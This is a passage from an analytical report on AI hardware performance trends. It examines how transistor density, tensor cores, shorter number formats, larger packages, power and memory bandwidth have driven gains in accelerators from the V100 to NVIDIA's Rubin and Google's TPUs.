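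Lu objected that the study confused a physical limit with Amdahl's law and dismissed parallelism too early. The headline figure combines the two limits, but Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also varied each one separately. When they raised the share of every program that could run in parallel to 99%, power still limited most of them to a speed-up of about 15. When they raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs stayed at or below 10 because too little of their work could run in parallel. For most of these programs, removing either limit alone would not have restored the old trend.

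Lu's objection is stronger for AI, which the study did not cover. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a graphics task that is easy to split across cores, the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Their model also left out specialised circuits, and they said the forecast would hold only if there was no breakthrough in manufacturing or chip design. In the interview with MIRI, Esmaeilzadeh named specialisation and approximate arithmetic as promising ways around the limit. Chipmakers later used both for AI, in the form of tensor cores and shorter number formats.

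### Growth since 2006

Prather fitted exponential trends to CPU and GPU performance between 2006 and 2023. In these fits, the performance of a single CPU core doubled about every 8.3 years, that of a whole CPU about every 2.5 years, and that of a GPU about every 2.0 years.

| | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Gain over 17 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single CPU core | 8.3 | 9% | 0.04 | 4× |
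| Whole CPU | 2.5 | 32% | 0.12 | 111× |
| GPU | 2.0 | 40% | 0.15 | 322× |

The performance of a whole CPU grew by a factor of 2^(0.28*t*) relative to that of a single core, so adding cores accounted for about 70% of the CPU's growth on a logarithmic scale. For work that can be divided among cores, this made up for most of the growth lost when clock speeds stalled, but growth on other work fell to a small fraction of its earlier rate.

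The gap between CPUs and GPUs is less certain than the gap between one core and many. Prather measured CPUs by their scores on PassMark, a benchmark that runs a range of ordinary tasks, and GPUs mostly by theoretical peak performance in 64-bit arithmetic. Performance on real programs does not always keep up with that peak. But the GPU trend also excludes tensor cores, so it misses much of the growth that matters for AI.

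Whole CPUs improved by 32% a year on PassMark, compared with the 16% or 23% that the dark-silicon study forecast for CPU-like chips. GPU peak performance grew by 40% a year, which would compound to about a 116-fold increase over 14 years, while the study forecast a 7.9-fold increase over the same length of time. Applying the study's figure to AI hardware would have produced a forecast more than ten times too low.

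The forecast looks more accurate when power is held constant, as the study assumed. Sun and colleagues found that the power of leading GPUs actually rose from about 150 to 300 watts, and their dies grew too. Peak performance per watt doubled only every three to four years, or 19 to 26% a year, which is close to the study's optimistic range. This agreement is partly luck, because an overestimate of clock speeds offset what the study missed by leaving out specialised circuits. The industry roadmap behind the 7.9 figure implied that an Intel Core 2 Duo design running at 3.06 GHz would reach 11.8 GHz at 8 nm, and no maker has sold a processor anywhere near that fast.

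Much of the growth in supercomputer performance depended on using more power. Prather found that the average performance of the 500 fastest machines doubled every 1.1 years before 2013 and every 2.0 years afterwards. Their average power use doubled every 1.8 years in the first period and every seven years in the second. Dividing performance by power gives an efficiency doubling time of about three years in both periods, although only some of the machines reported their power use. Performance growth slowed because operators were no longer adding power as quickly.

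## What specialised circuits and shorter number formats added

Prather's GPU trend, a doubling every two years, leaves out tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI. The A100's 16-fold speed-up from 16-bit tensor cores comes partly from the shorter numbers and partly from the tensor cores themselves. Epoch AI's chip data include 16-bit speeds on ordinary cores, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

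| Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 16 | 19.5 | 67 |
| 16-bit, ordinary cores | 31 | 78 | 130 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 990 |
| Gain from halving the bits | 2× | 4× | 2× |
| Gain from tensor cores | 4× | 4× | 7.5× |
| **Both together** | **8×** | **16×** | **15×** |

Both gains raise operations per transistor per cycle, so neither requires denser transistors.

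### How a matrix circuit saves transistors and energy

Most of the energy in a simple calculation goes into handling instructions and moving data. Mark Horowitz estimated the energy used in each step in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read or write a register | 6 |
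| Control one instruction in a fast CPU core | 20–40 |
| Read a number from off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a CPU core reads both from registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, and writes back the result. These reads and the write take 18 picojoules, and controlling the instruction takes another 20 to 40. The multiplication itself uses 1.1 picojoules, or 2 to 3% of the total.

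General-purpose and specialised chips also divide their silicon area differently. In a core of Intel's Skylake CPUs, control circuits take up 30% of the area and arithmetic circuits 21%. In the second version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for neural networks, control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%.

A matrix circuit does many multiplications for each instruction and each number it reads. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe NVIDIA's first tensor core, from 2017, which multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in a single clock cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result took four multiplications and four additions, so the circuit did 64 multiply-adds per cycle. Ordinary cores doing the same work one step at a time would read three numbers and write one for each multiply-add, or 256 register accesses in total. The tensor core read 48 numbers and wrote 16, a quarter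 as many accesses.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-adds, but the circuit reads and writes only 4*n*² numbers. Later tensor cores therefore handle larger blocks. The A100's speed works out to 256 multiply-adds per tensor core per cycle.

Google's TPU uses a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described in the 1970s. The array multiplies two matrices using a grid of multiply-add units, each holding one number from the first matrix. Numbers from the second matrix enter at one edge and move one unit further each clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the incoming number by its own, adds the product to a running total, and passes the total to the next unit in its column. The finished sums come out at the end of each column. When full, a grid with 256 units on each side takes in 256 new numbers and does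 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle, without going back to memory between steps.

These circuits are efficient only at the work they were built for. If a program loads a 100×100 matrix into a 256×256 grid of units, it uses only 15% of them. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) ranks tensor arrays above GPUs in operations per watt but below them in flexibility, and estimates that adapting code to tensor arrays takes longer than adapting it to GPUs.

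### Why halving the bits more than halves a multiplier

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a string of significant digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significant digits. Much as in long multiplication, it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers need 16 of these small products and two two-digit numbers need four, so the size of this part of the circuit grows with the square of the number of significant digits.

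| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (more precise version) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The significant bits include a leading 1 that the chip does not store. BF16, which Google developed, has as many exponent bits as FP32 and so covers the same range of sizes with less precision.

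Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the number of one-bit products by a factor of 4.8. Energy falls by less, about 3.4-fold on Horowitz's estimates, partly because the circuits that handle exponents and rounding shrink less. According to StatNano (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, says multiplication energy is proportional to the square of the number of bits.

Shortening the number format usually increases a chip's speed by less than it shrinks the multipliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles throughput. One reason for the gap is that the wiring feeding the multipliers can carry only twice as many numbers when each is half as long. Another is that designers often keep running totals in a longer format, so the adders shrink less than the multipliers.

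Very short formats also require extra storage and computation. FP4 can represent only 15 values, from −6 to 6, so programs divide a network's numbers into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block. In one common version, 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor, which raises the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per number. In tests of 8-bit formats, NVIDIA found that handling the scaling factors reduced the speed-up over 16-bit arithmetic, especially for small matrices.

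### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators that AI developers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. Peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, or 0.13 OOM a year. Transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, or 0.10 OOM a year, and clock speeds showed no significant change. On a logarithmic scale, additional transistors therefore account for about four-fifths of the growth in FP32 speed.

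Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in newer formats with its own FP32 speed. The average gain was about 5-fold for TF32, 8-fold for FP16 on tensor cores and 13-fold for INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers. On the H100, the gains were about 7-fold, 15-fold and 30-fold. FP32 speed, doubling every 2.3 years, would take 5.3, 6.9 and 8.5 years to match the average gains. These averages cover only chips with dedicated support for the shorter format, and they reflect matrix circuits as well as shorter numbers.

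Epoch AI's current average speedups over FP32 are 6-fold for TF32, 11-fold for FP16 on tensor cores and 13-fold for INT8. Epoch AI also states that the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, although the speeds in its table give a ratio of 30. The 59-fold figure matches NVIDIA's rating with "sparsity". Since 2020, tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero if at least two numbers in each group of four consecutive numbers are zero, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. A network that does not meet this condition gets none of the extra speed.

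Epoch AI has also published several growth rates for accelerators.

| Epoch AI's measure | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raw" operations per second, at the launch of its hardware database | 20% | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| 16-bit operations per second, current data | 36% | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| Performance per chip since 2015 | about 60% | 0.20 | 1.5 |

The first two rates are hard to reconcile, because Epoch AI describes tensor cores and shorter formats as further gains on top of each rate. Epoch AI did not define "raw" when it published the 20% figure. The period covered may explain part of the difference, since a trend based mainly on recent chips would show slower growth. In the current data, FP32 speed rose about 44% a year from NVIDIA's GTX 280 in 2008 to its P100 in 2016, and about 24% a year from the P100 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025.

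The 16-bit data may also overstate recent growth because they mix two kinds of speed. In the column for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI lists the tensor-core speed for NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X, but the much lower speed of the ordinary cores for the A100 and H100. This cannot fully explain the 16-bit trend, however, because Epoch AI reports a similar trend for 32-bit arithmetic.

The 60% figure includes gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same rate, 1.6-fold a year, for the chips in leading AI supercomputers. If the 11-fold average gain from 16-bit tensor cores arrived over ten years, it contributed 0.10 OOM a year, half of the 0.20 OOM total. This matches Epoch AI's statement that the newer formats account for about half of the improvement since their introduction. The remaining 0.10 OOM is equivalent to growth of about 26%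 a year, which is between the two lower figures.

Trends for a single format also depend on how designers divide the silicon. FP32 speed rose only about 6% a year between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, while 16-bit tensor speed rose 37% a year. INT8 speed on Blackwell Ultra is about one-thirtieth of that on the GB200, an earlier Blackwell product, so a forecaster who looked only at INT8 would wrongly conclude that NVIDIA's chips had become much slower.

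### NVIDIA's account of its thousandfold gain

In *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023), Dally presented NVIDIA's explanation of how a single GPU had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years at inference (running a trained network). His chart rises from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. A later version of the slide, on the National Academies website, adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

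| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share (log scale) | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| Larger silicon area | – | – | 2× |
| **Total** | **1,000×** | **100%** | **about 5,000×** |

NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts this record with the previous generation of chip design, when engineers relied mainly on smaller and faster transistors. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a popular name for the rapid growth in GPU performance.

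The thousandfold figure compares the K20X's performance on 32-bit numbers with the H100's on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise such comparisons because shorter formats can do less, and calculate that Huang's law gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate.

Epoch AI adjusts for this with a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore leaves a chip's score unchanged. Without sparsity, the H100 scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 and the K20X scores 3.94 × 32 = 126. The gain is 127-fold, or 62% a year, compared with about 100% a year on NVIDIA's chart.

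Dally's breakdown also understates how much manufacturing contributed. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 35% of the thousandfold gain, but Dally credits the manufacturing process with 13%. His other categories must therefore include much of the benefit of the extra transistors. Tensor cores, for example, are large circuits that designers had room to add only because of newer processes.

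Comparing the two versions of the slide shows a fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two, more silicon for another factor of two, and the manufacturing process for a factor of 1.2. Sparsity and more powerful instructions added no further gain. Dally nevertheless sees the chart as only the beginning of Huang's law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*.

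### Whether the gains are running out

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialisation has diminishing returns. They used data on thousands of chips to estimate how much faster transistors alone should make a chip, and attributed any further gain to specialisation. In video decoders, graphics chips, neural-network accelerators and Bitcoin miners, they found that design changes brought large gains when a field was new or moved to a different kind of chip, but that most progress in mature fields came from better transistors. They expected gains from specialisation to stall when transistor growth did, because there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a given number of transistors.

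Horowitz estimates that controlling an instruction on an ordinary core takes about 18 to 36 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. Matrix circuits save much of that energy by doing many multiplications per instruction. If one instruction covers the 256 multiplications that an A100 tensor core does per cycle, the multiplications take about 280 picojoules and control adds only 7 to 14%. A larger matrix circuit could save at most that overhead, plus some of the energy for moving data.

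Number formats have a firmer limit, because chipmakers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Epoch AI concludes that most of the easy gains from lower precision are gone. Researchers have tried networks whose weights (the numbers a network learns) can take only two or three values, but Dropbox's *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI* explains that these make poor use of current tensor cores. In January 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy similarly called the easy gains from specialised chips as a whole "largely harvested" and argued that further progress would need new algorithms, models and chip designs as well as better manufacturing technology.

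Charles Leiserson, who helped devise the systolic array, is more optimistic about what can replace transistor scaling. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues identified more efficient software, better algorithms and simpler hardware as sources of further gains. In their main example, they multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours, and rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster. They then also divided the work among the cores, arranged it to suit the on-chip memory and used the processor's instructions for doing several calculations at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program.

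That gain came from using existing hardware better, so the computer's peak performance did not change. The final program ran at about 40% of peak. AI developers already use highly optimised matrix programs, and Constantin estimates that the best training runs reach 30 to 75% of peak. Perfect software could therefore make those runs only 1.3 to 3.3 times faster at doing the same operations. Better algorithms could give larger speedups by reducing the number of operations, but forecasters such as Cotra count that reduction separately from hardware. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from these sources to be uneven and sporadic.

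Developers also have some room to use the short formats that chips already support. In late 2025 Reuther and colleagues described 16-bit numbers as the default for training, with some favourable results from FP8 and even FP4. By the rule that halving the bits doubles throughput, a developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit training could raise peak speed up to fourfold without better chips. A growth rate measured in 16-bit operations would not include this gain.

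Reuther and colleagues also note that an accelerator from Groq, made on an old 12 nm process, often outperforms chips made on newer ones. This shows that design can matter more than density in a comparison of two chips at one moment. It is weaker evidence about growth over time, because a company can switch to a better design only once, and Groq has announced that its next chip will use a newer process.

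Performance has also kept growing on chips that already had specialised matrix circuits, with no shortening of the number format. Google's TPUs used systolic arrays in both 2017 and 2025, and their BF16 speed rose from 46 to 2,300 teraFLOP/s between those years. Over about the same period, the 16-bit tensor speed of NVIDIA's chips rose from 125 teraFLOP/s on the V100 to 2,500 on Blackwell Ultra, or 44% a year.

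Most of NVIDIA's 20-fold gain, however, came from using more transistors. The V100 has 21 billion transistors and Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion, on two dies instead of one. That is a 10-fold increase, which leaves only a factor of two for clock speed and better design combined. Epoch AI's FP32 data show a similar pattern, with transistors accounting for four-fifths of the growth. These results support Fuchs and Wentzlaff. Once chipmakers have adopted matrix circuits and settled on a format, further growth depends mainly on density and silicon area. Over the past decade, shorter formats and matrix circuits hid much of the effect of slower density growth on headline performance, but they can add less in the next decade.

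### A one-off gain mistaken for a growth rate

Suppose accelerator performance doubles every 2.3 years, apart from a single 8-fold gain when chipmakers adopt 16-bit tensor cores. A forecaster measures performance over eight years that include this gain and extends the trend for another ten.

| | Eight years measured | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, doubling every 2.3 years | 11× | 20× |
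| Gain from 16-bit tensor cores | 8× | none |
| **Actual growth** | **89×** | **20×** |
| Growth the forecaster expects | – | 270× |

The forecaster sees 89-fold growth in eight years, which is 75% a year, and at that rate performance would grow about 270-fold in ten years. It actually grows 20-fold, so the forecast is more than 13 times too high. The error is larger than the original 8-fold gain because the forecast covers a longer period than the data. In general:

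**overestimate = (one-off gain)^(years forecast ÷ years measured)**

A longer record would reduce the error, but with 16 years of data instead of eight, the same gain would still make the forecast 3.7 times too high.

Forecasts can also be too low because they leave out one-off gains. A forecaster in 2016 who projected only steady FP32 growth would have missed the gain from tensor cores, making the forecast for AI hardware about eight times too low. One-off gains can look like steady growth as long as new ones keep arriving. For number formats, the remaining gain has a rough limit. If chipmakers went from 4 bits to 1 over the next ten years, and each halving doubled speed, the total gain would be fourfold, or 0.06 OOM a year. Dally credits shorter formats with a 16-fold gain in the decade to the H100, which is twice that rate.

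## Larger packages, more power and slower memory

NVIDIA's Rubin, released in 2026, can do about 32 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100 of 2017. The table gives NVIDIA's specifications for five generations of its datacentre chips. Performance is for tensor cores without sparsity, and power is the rated maximum. The areas for the B200 and Rubin, which have two dies each, assume that every die is as large as the H100's.

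| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 815 | 826 | 814 | about 1,630 | about 1,630 |
| Density (million per mm²) | 26 | 66 | 98 | 128 | 206 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | – |
| 16-bit performance (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | about 4,000 |

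Dividing each gain in performance by the gains in density and area leaves the combined contribution of clock speed and design.

| Step | Density | Area | Clock and design | Performance | Share from density (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 2.5× | about 100% |
| A100 to H100 | 1.5× | 1.0× | 2.1× | 3.2× | 35% |
| H100 to B200 | 1.3× | 2.0× | 0.9× | 2.3× | 32% |
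| B200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.8× | 83% |
| **V100 to Rubin** | **8.0×** | **2.0×** | **2.0×** | **32×** | **60%** |

From the V100 to the H100, transistor density rose 3.8-fold and performance rose eightfold on dies of almost the same size. The remaining factor of two came from the H100's faster clock and larger tensor cores. From the H100 to Rubin, performance rose fourfold because density and area each doubled, while clock speed and design together added nothing.

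These figures understate Rubin's improvement, because NVIDIA's designers devoted much of the new silicon to arithmetic on shorter numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compares 50 petaFLOP/s (50,000 teraFLOP/s) in NVIDIA's 4-bit format with 10 for Blackwell, a fivefold gain. But the 50 petaFLOP/s is for inference, and Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, assumes it relies on sparsity. NVIDIA's figure for training in the same format is 35 petaFLOP/s, a 3.5-fold gain.

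### Chiplets, packages and wafers

The area column hardly changes from the V100 to the H100 because those dies were already near the reticle limit. A standard lithography machine exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100 fills 95% of it. The newest machines print finer patterns but expose only half that field. Designers using them for large chips will have to join two exposures or make smaller dies.

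Putting several dies in one package gets around the limit. Such dies, often called chiplets, can also reduce waste. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

**share of good dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)**

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 44% of dies the size of the H100's would have no defects, compared with 82% of dies a quarter as large. A maker can test the small dies and assemble only the good ones, which wastes less silicon. The saving is smaller in practice, because makers can also use flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts. NVIDIA sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 multiprocessors enabled. Designers can also make chiplets on different processes and reserve the newest and most expensive process for arithmetic.

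The B200 and Rubin gain little from this effect because their main dies are as large as lithography allows. NVIDIA joins the two dies with a link called NV-HBI so that they work as a single GPU. In Blackwell, this link carries 10 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, about 11 times the 0.9 terabytes a second that one H100 can exchange with other GPUs. Ordinary circuit boards cannot provide so many fine connections, so packaging companies mount the dies on a base layer with very dense wiring, alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

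These base layers are growing quickly. In 2025 TSMC announced packages for 2027 with about 8,000 square millimetres of room, or 9.5 times the reticle limit. The memory stacks take up part of that space.

Cerebras, a chip company, goes furthest by leaving the wafer whole. It uses a special TSMC process to run wires across the gaps where manufacturers normally cut the dies apart, and it builds in spare cores to replace defective ones. Its WSE-3 is 21.5 centimetres on each side, with an area of about 46,000 square millimetres. 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese article on inference chips, gives it 4 trillion transistors and 125 petaFLOP/s. It has 50 times as many transistors as the H100 on 57 times the area, so its higher transistor count comes entirely from its size, and its density is slightly lower.

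Wafer size also limits this source of growth. The standard wafer is 30 centimetres across, and the WSE-3 is about the largest square that fits on it. Suppose performance per package keeps growing at the rate from the H100 to Rubin, 0.15 OOM a year, while density grows at only the 0.03 OOM a year that TSMC's whole-chip figures imply. If clock speed and design still add nothing, area has to grow by 0.12 OOM a year, or 16-fold in ten years. The package of 2036 would then need 32 full-size dies, which together would have more than half the area of the WSE-3.

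### Performance per package, per square millimetre and per watt

Whether a two-die package counts as progress depends on what limits the buyer.

| 16-bit performance | V100 to B200 | OOMs per year | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per package | 18× | 0.18 | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| Per square millimetre | 9.0× | 0.14 | 1.1× | 1.8× |
| Per watt | 5.4× | 0.10 | 1.6× | 0.8–1.0× |

Most of the B200's performance gain over the H100 came from putting more silicon in one package. The B200 came out two years later, but its performance per square millimetre was only 14% higher. A second die costs about as much to make as the first, so doubling the area does little for price-performance unless the maker accepts a lower profit on each die. The larger package does help buyers whose work depends on fast communication, because links inside a package are much faster than links between packages.

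Power matters more to a company that has already secured a site and its electricity supply. Performance per watt doubled every 2.9 years from the V100 to the B200. Epoch AI found almost the same doubling time, 3.0 years, for 32-bit arithmetic on AI accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. Performance per package grew faster than performance per watt only because each package's power use rose from 300 to 1,000 watts. At a site with a fixed supply, replacing V100s with B200s would have raised total performance about fivefold, compared with the 18-fold gain per package.

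The range for Rubin comes from trade reports that put its power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the version. If those figures are right, its 16-bit performance per watt is no better than the B200's and may be worse. Its 4-bit performance per watt, based on NVIDIA's figure for training, is 1.5 to 1.9 times the B200's. Developers therefore get most of Rubin's efficiency gain only if they can use short number formats.

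Per-chip figures also depend on what the maker counts as a chip. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* describes an earlier plan in which NVIDIA would have counted each Rubin die as a GPU and called a rack with 72 packages the NVL144. NVIDIA instead counts packages and sells the rack as the NVL72. Counting dies would have put Rubin slightly below the B200 on a chart of performance per GPU, with no change to the hardware. Forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring performance per dollar or per watt.

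### Arithmetic intensity and the memory wall

Peak performance assumes that numbers reach the arithmetic units as fast as the units can use them. An H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its HBM. To stay fully busy, it must do 300 operations for every byte it reads. The number of operations a program does per byte moved is its arithmetic intensity, and it sets a ceiling on speed:

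**highest speed = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Large matrix multiplications pass this test easily. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves about 100 million bytes, so the intensity is about 1,365 operations per byte. Training consists mostly of such multiplications, so it can get fairly close to peak.

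Generating text is different because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A model with 30 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 60 gigabytes of memory. For each new token, the chip reads every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1. The H100 takes 18 milliseconds to read the weights, while the arithmetic would take only 0.06 milliseconds. It therefore produces about 55 tokens a second and runs at 0.3% of its peak.

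Operators raise the intensity by serving many users at once, because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to every user's next token. With 100 users the intensity is 100, and the chip reaches up to a third of its peak. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation, called the KV cache, and has to read each user's cache separately. Suppose each conversation is long enough that its cache takes up 2 gigabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after storing the weights it has room for only ten users. It then reads 80 gigabytes to produce ten tokens.

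| Task on an H100 | Operations per byte | Highest share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two large matrices | 1,365 | 100% |
| Generating text for 100 users, short conversations | about 100 | 33% |
| Generating text for 10 users, long conversations | about 7.5 | 2.5% |
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 0.3% |

NVIDIA's H200 is a nearly clean test of how memory affects performance, because it has the same die and peak performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, reports that the H200 reaches up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Bandwidth rose by a factor of only about 1.4, from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second. The rest of the gain probably came from the larger memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, which lets the chip serve more users at once. The 1.9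 is a best case, but a chart of peak FLOP/s would not show a gain of any size.

### Whether memory is falling further behind

In Epoch AI's study of accelerators released up to 2023, memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, while 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. Memory also grew more slowly than performance in Google's TPUs, though both grew faster than in Epoch AI's study.

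| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | TPU v7 | Gain, v2 to v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 performance (teraFLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,300 | 50× |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 1,228 | 2,765 | 7,370 | 12× |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 | 12× |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 77 | 137 | 224 | 166 | 312 | 4.1× |

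Over the eight years from v2 to v7, peak performance grew 63% a year and bandwidth 37%. Memory bandwidth would limit a program with an intensity of 50 on all of these chips, so the program could run only 12 times faster on v7 than on v2. A program with an intensity above 312 could run 50 times faster. The gap does not have to widen with every generation. With the v5p, Google raised bandwidth more than peak performance, and the required intensity fell by a quarter.

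NVIDIA has recently moved in the same direction. According to 3DTested, the plan for Rubin was roughly 13 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, while Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives up to 22. Both give a 4-bit peak of 50 petaFLOP/s, so NVIDIA raised the bandwidth by about 70% without raising that peak. At 22 terabytes a second, Rubin needs about 180 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, compared with 300 on the H100. To reach its 4-bit peak for training, it needs about 1,600. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip does four operations per byte for a single user and would need about 400 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 180 users with 16-bit numbers.

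Other designs keep more data on the chip. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth. It needs only about six operations per byte to reach its stated peak. But 44 gigabytes holds only 22 billion 16-bit weights, so a large model must be spread across several wafers. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for inference, combines extra SRAM with 288 gigabytes of HBM, which 虎嗅网 lists at 8,601 gigabytes a second. The extra SRAM takes up silicon that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

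### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates chips by how much inference they can do, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index models agentic workloads, in which an AI system takes many steps and uses tools. These workloads produce long conversations and therefore large KV caches.

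The index shows that useful performance on these workloads has grown faster than peak performance, despite the memory wall. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300, which contains NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU, has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. The GB300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times the H100's.

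Memory capacity helps explain how the gap can be so large. Consider a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stored in 4 bits each, the weights take up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has only 640, so an operator needs two servers, which leaves about 30 gigabytes per chip for conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 277 per chip after storing the weights. Each GB300 therefore has about nine times as much room for conversations as an H100, although it has only 3.6 times as much memory.

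Connections between chips also affect capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same Blackwell Ultra silicon. Part of the 25-fold gain therefore comes from the rack rather than the chip.

It would be a mistake to extend this 25-fold gain as a trend, because much of it may be a one-off. The chips were released about three years apart, so the gain is equivalent to growth of nearly 200% a year. But H100s perform especially badly on models that barely fit in their memory. Once a model fits comfortably, adding more memory brings smaller gains, unless developers keep building larger models or running longer conversations.

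Growth across all installed chips has been less extreme. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the growing number of chips, so neither measures improvement per chip. Counting only FLOP/s would have understated that year's growth in inference capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

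An index of this kind also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies cites results from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Total output therefore differed 61-fold on the same type of hardware. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for the Vera Rubin rack than for the older GB300 rack, but that figure applies at 160 tokens a second per user, which may be close to the older rack's limit.

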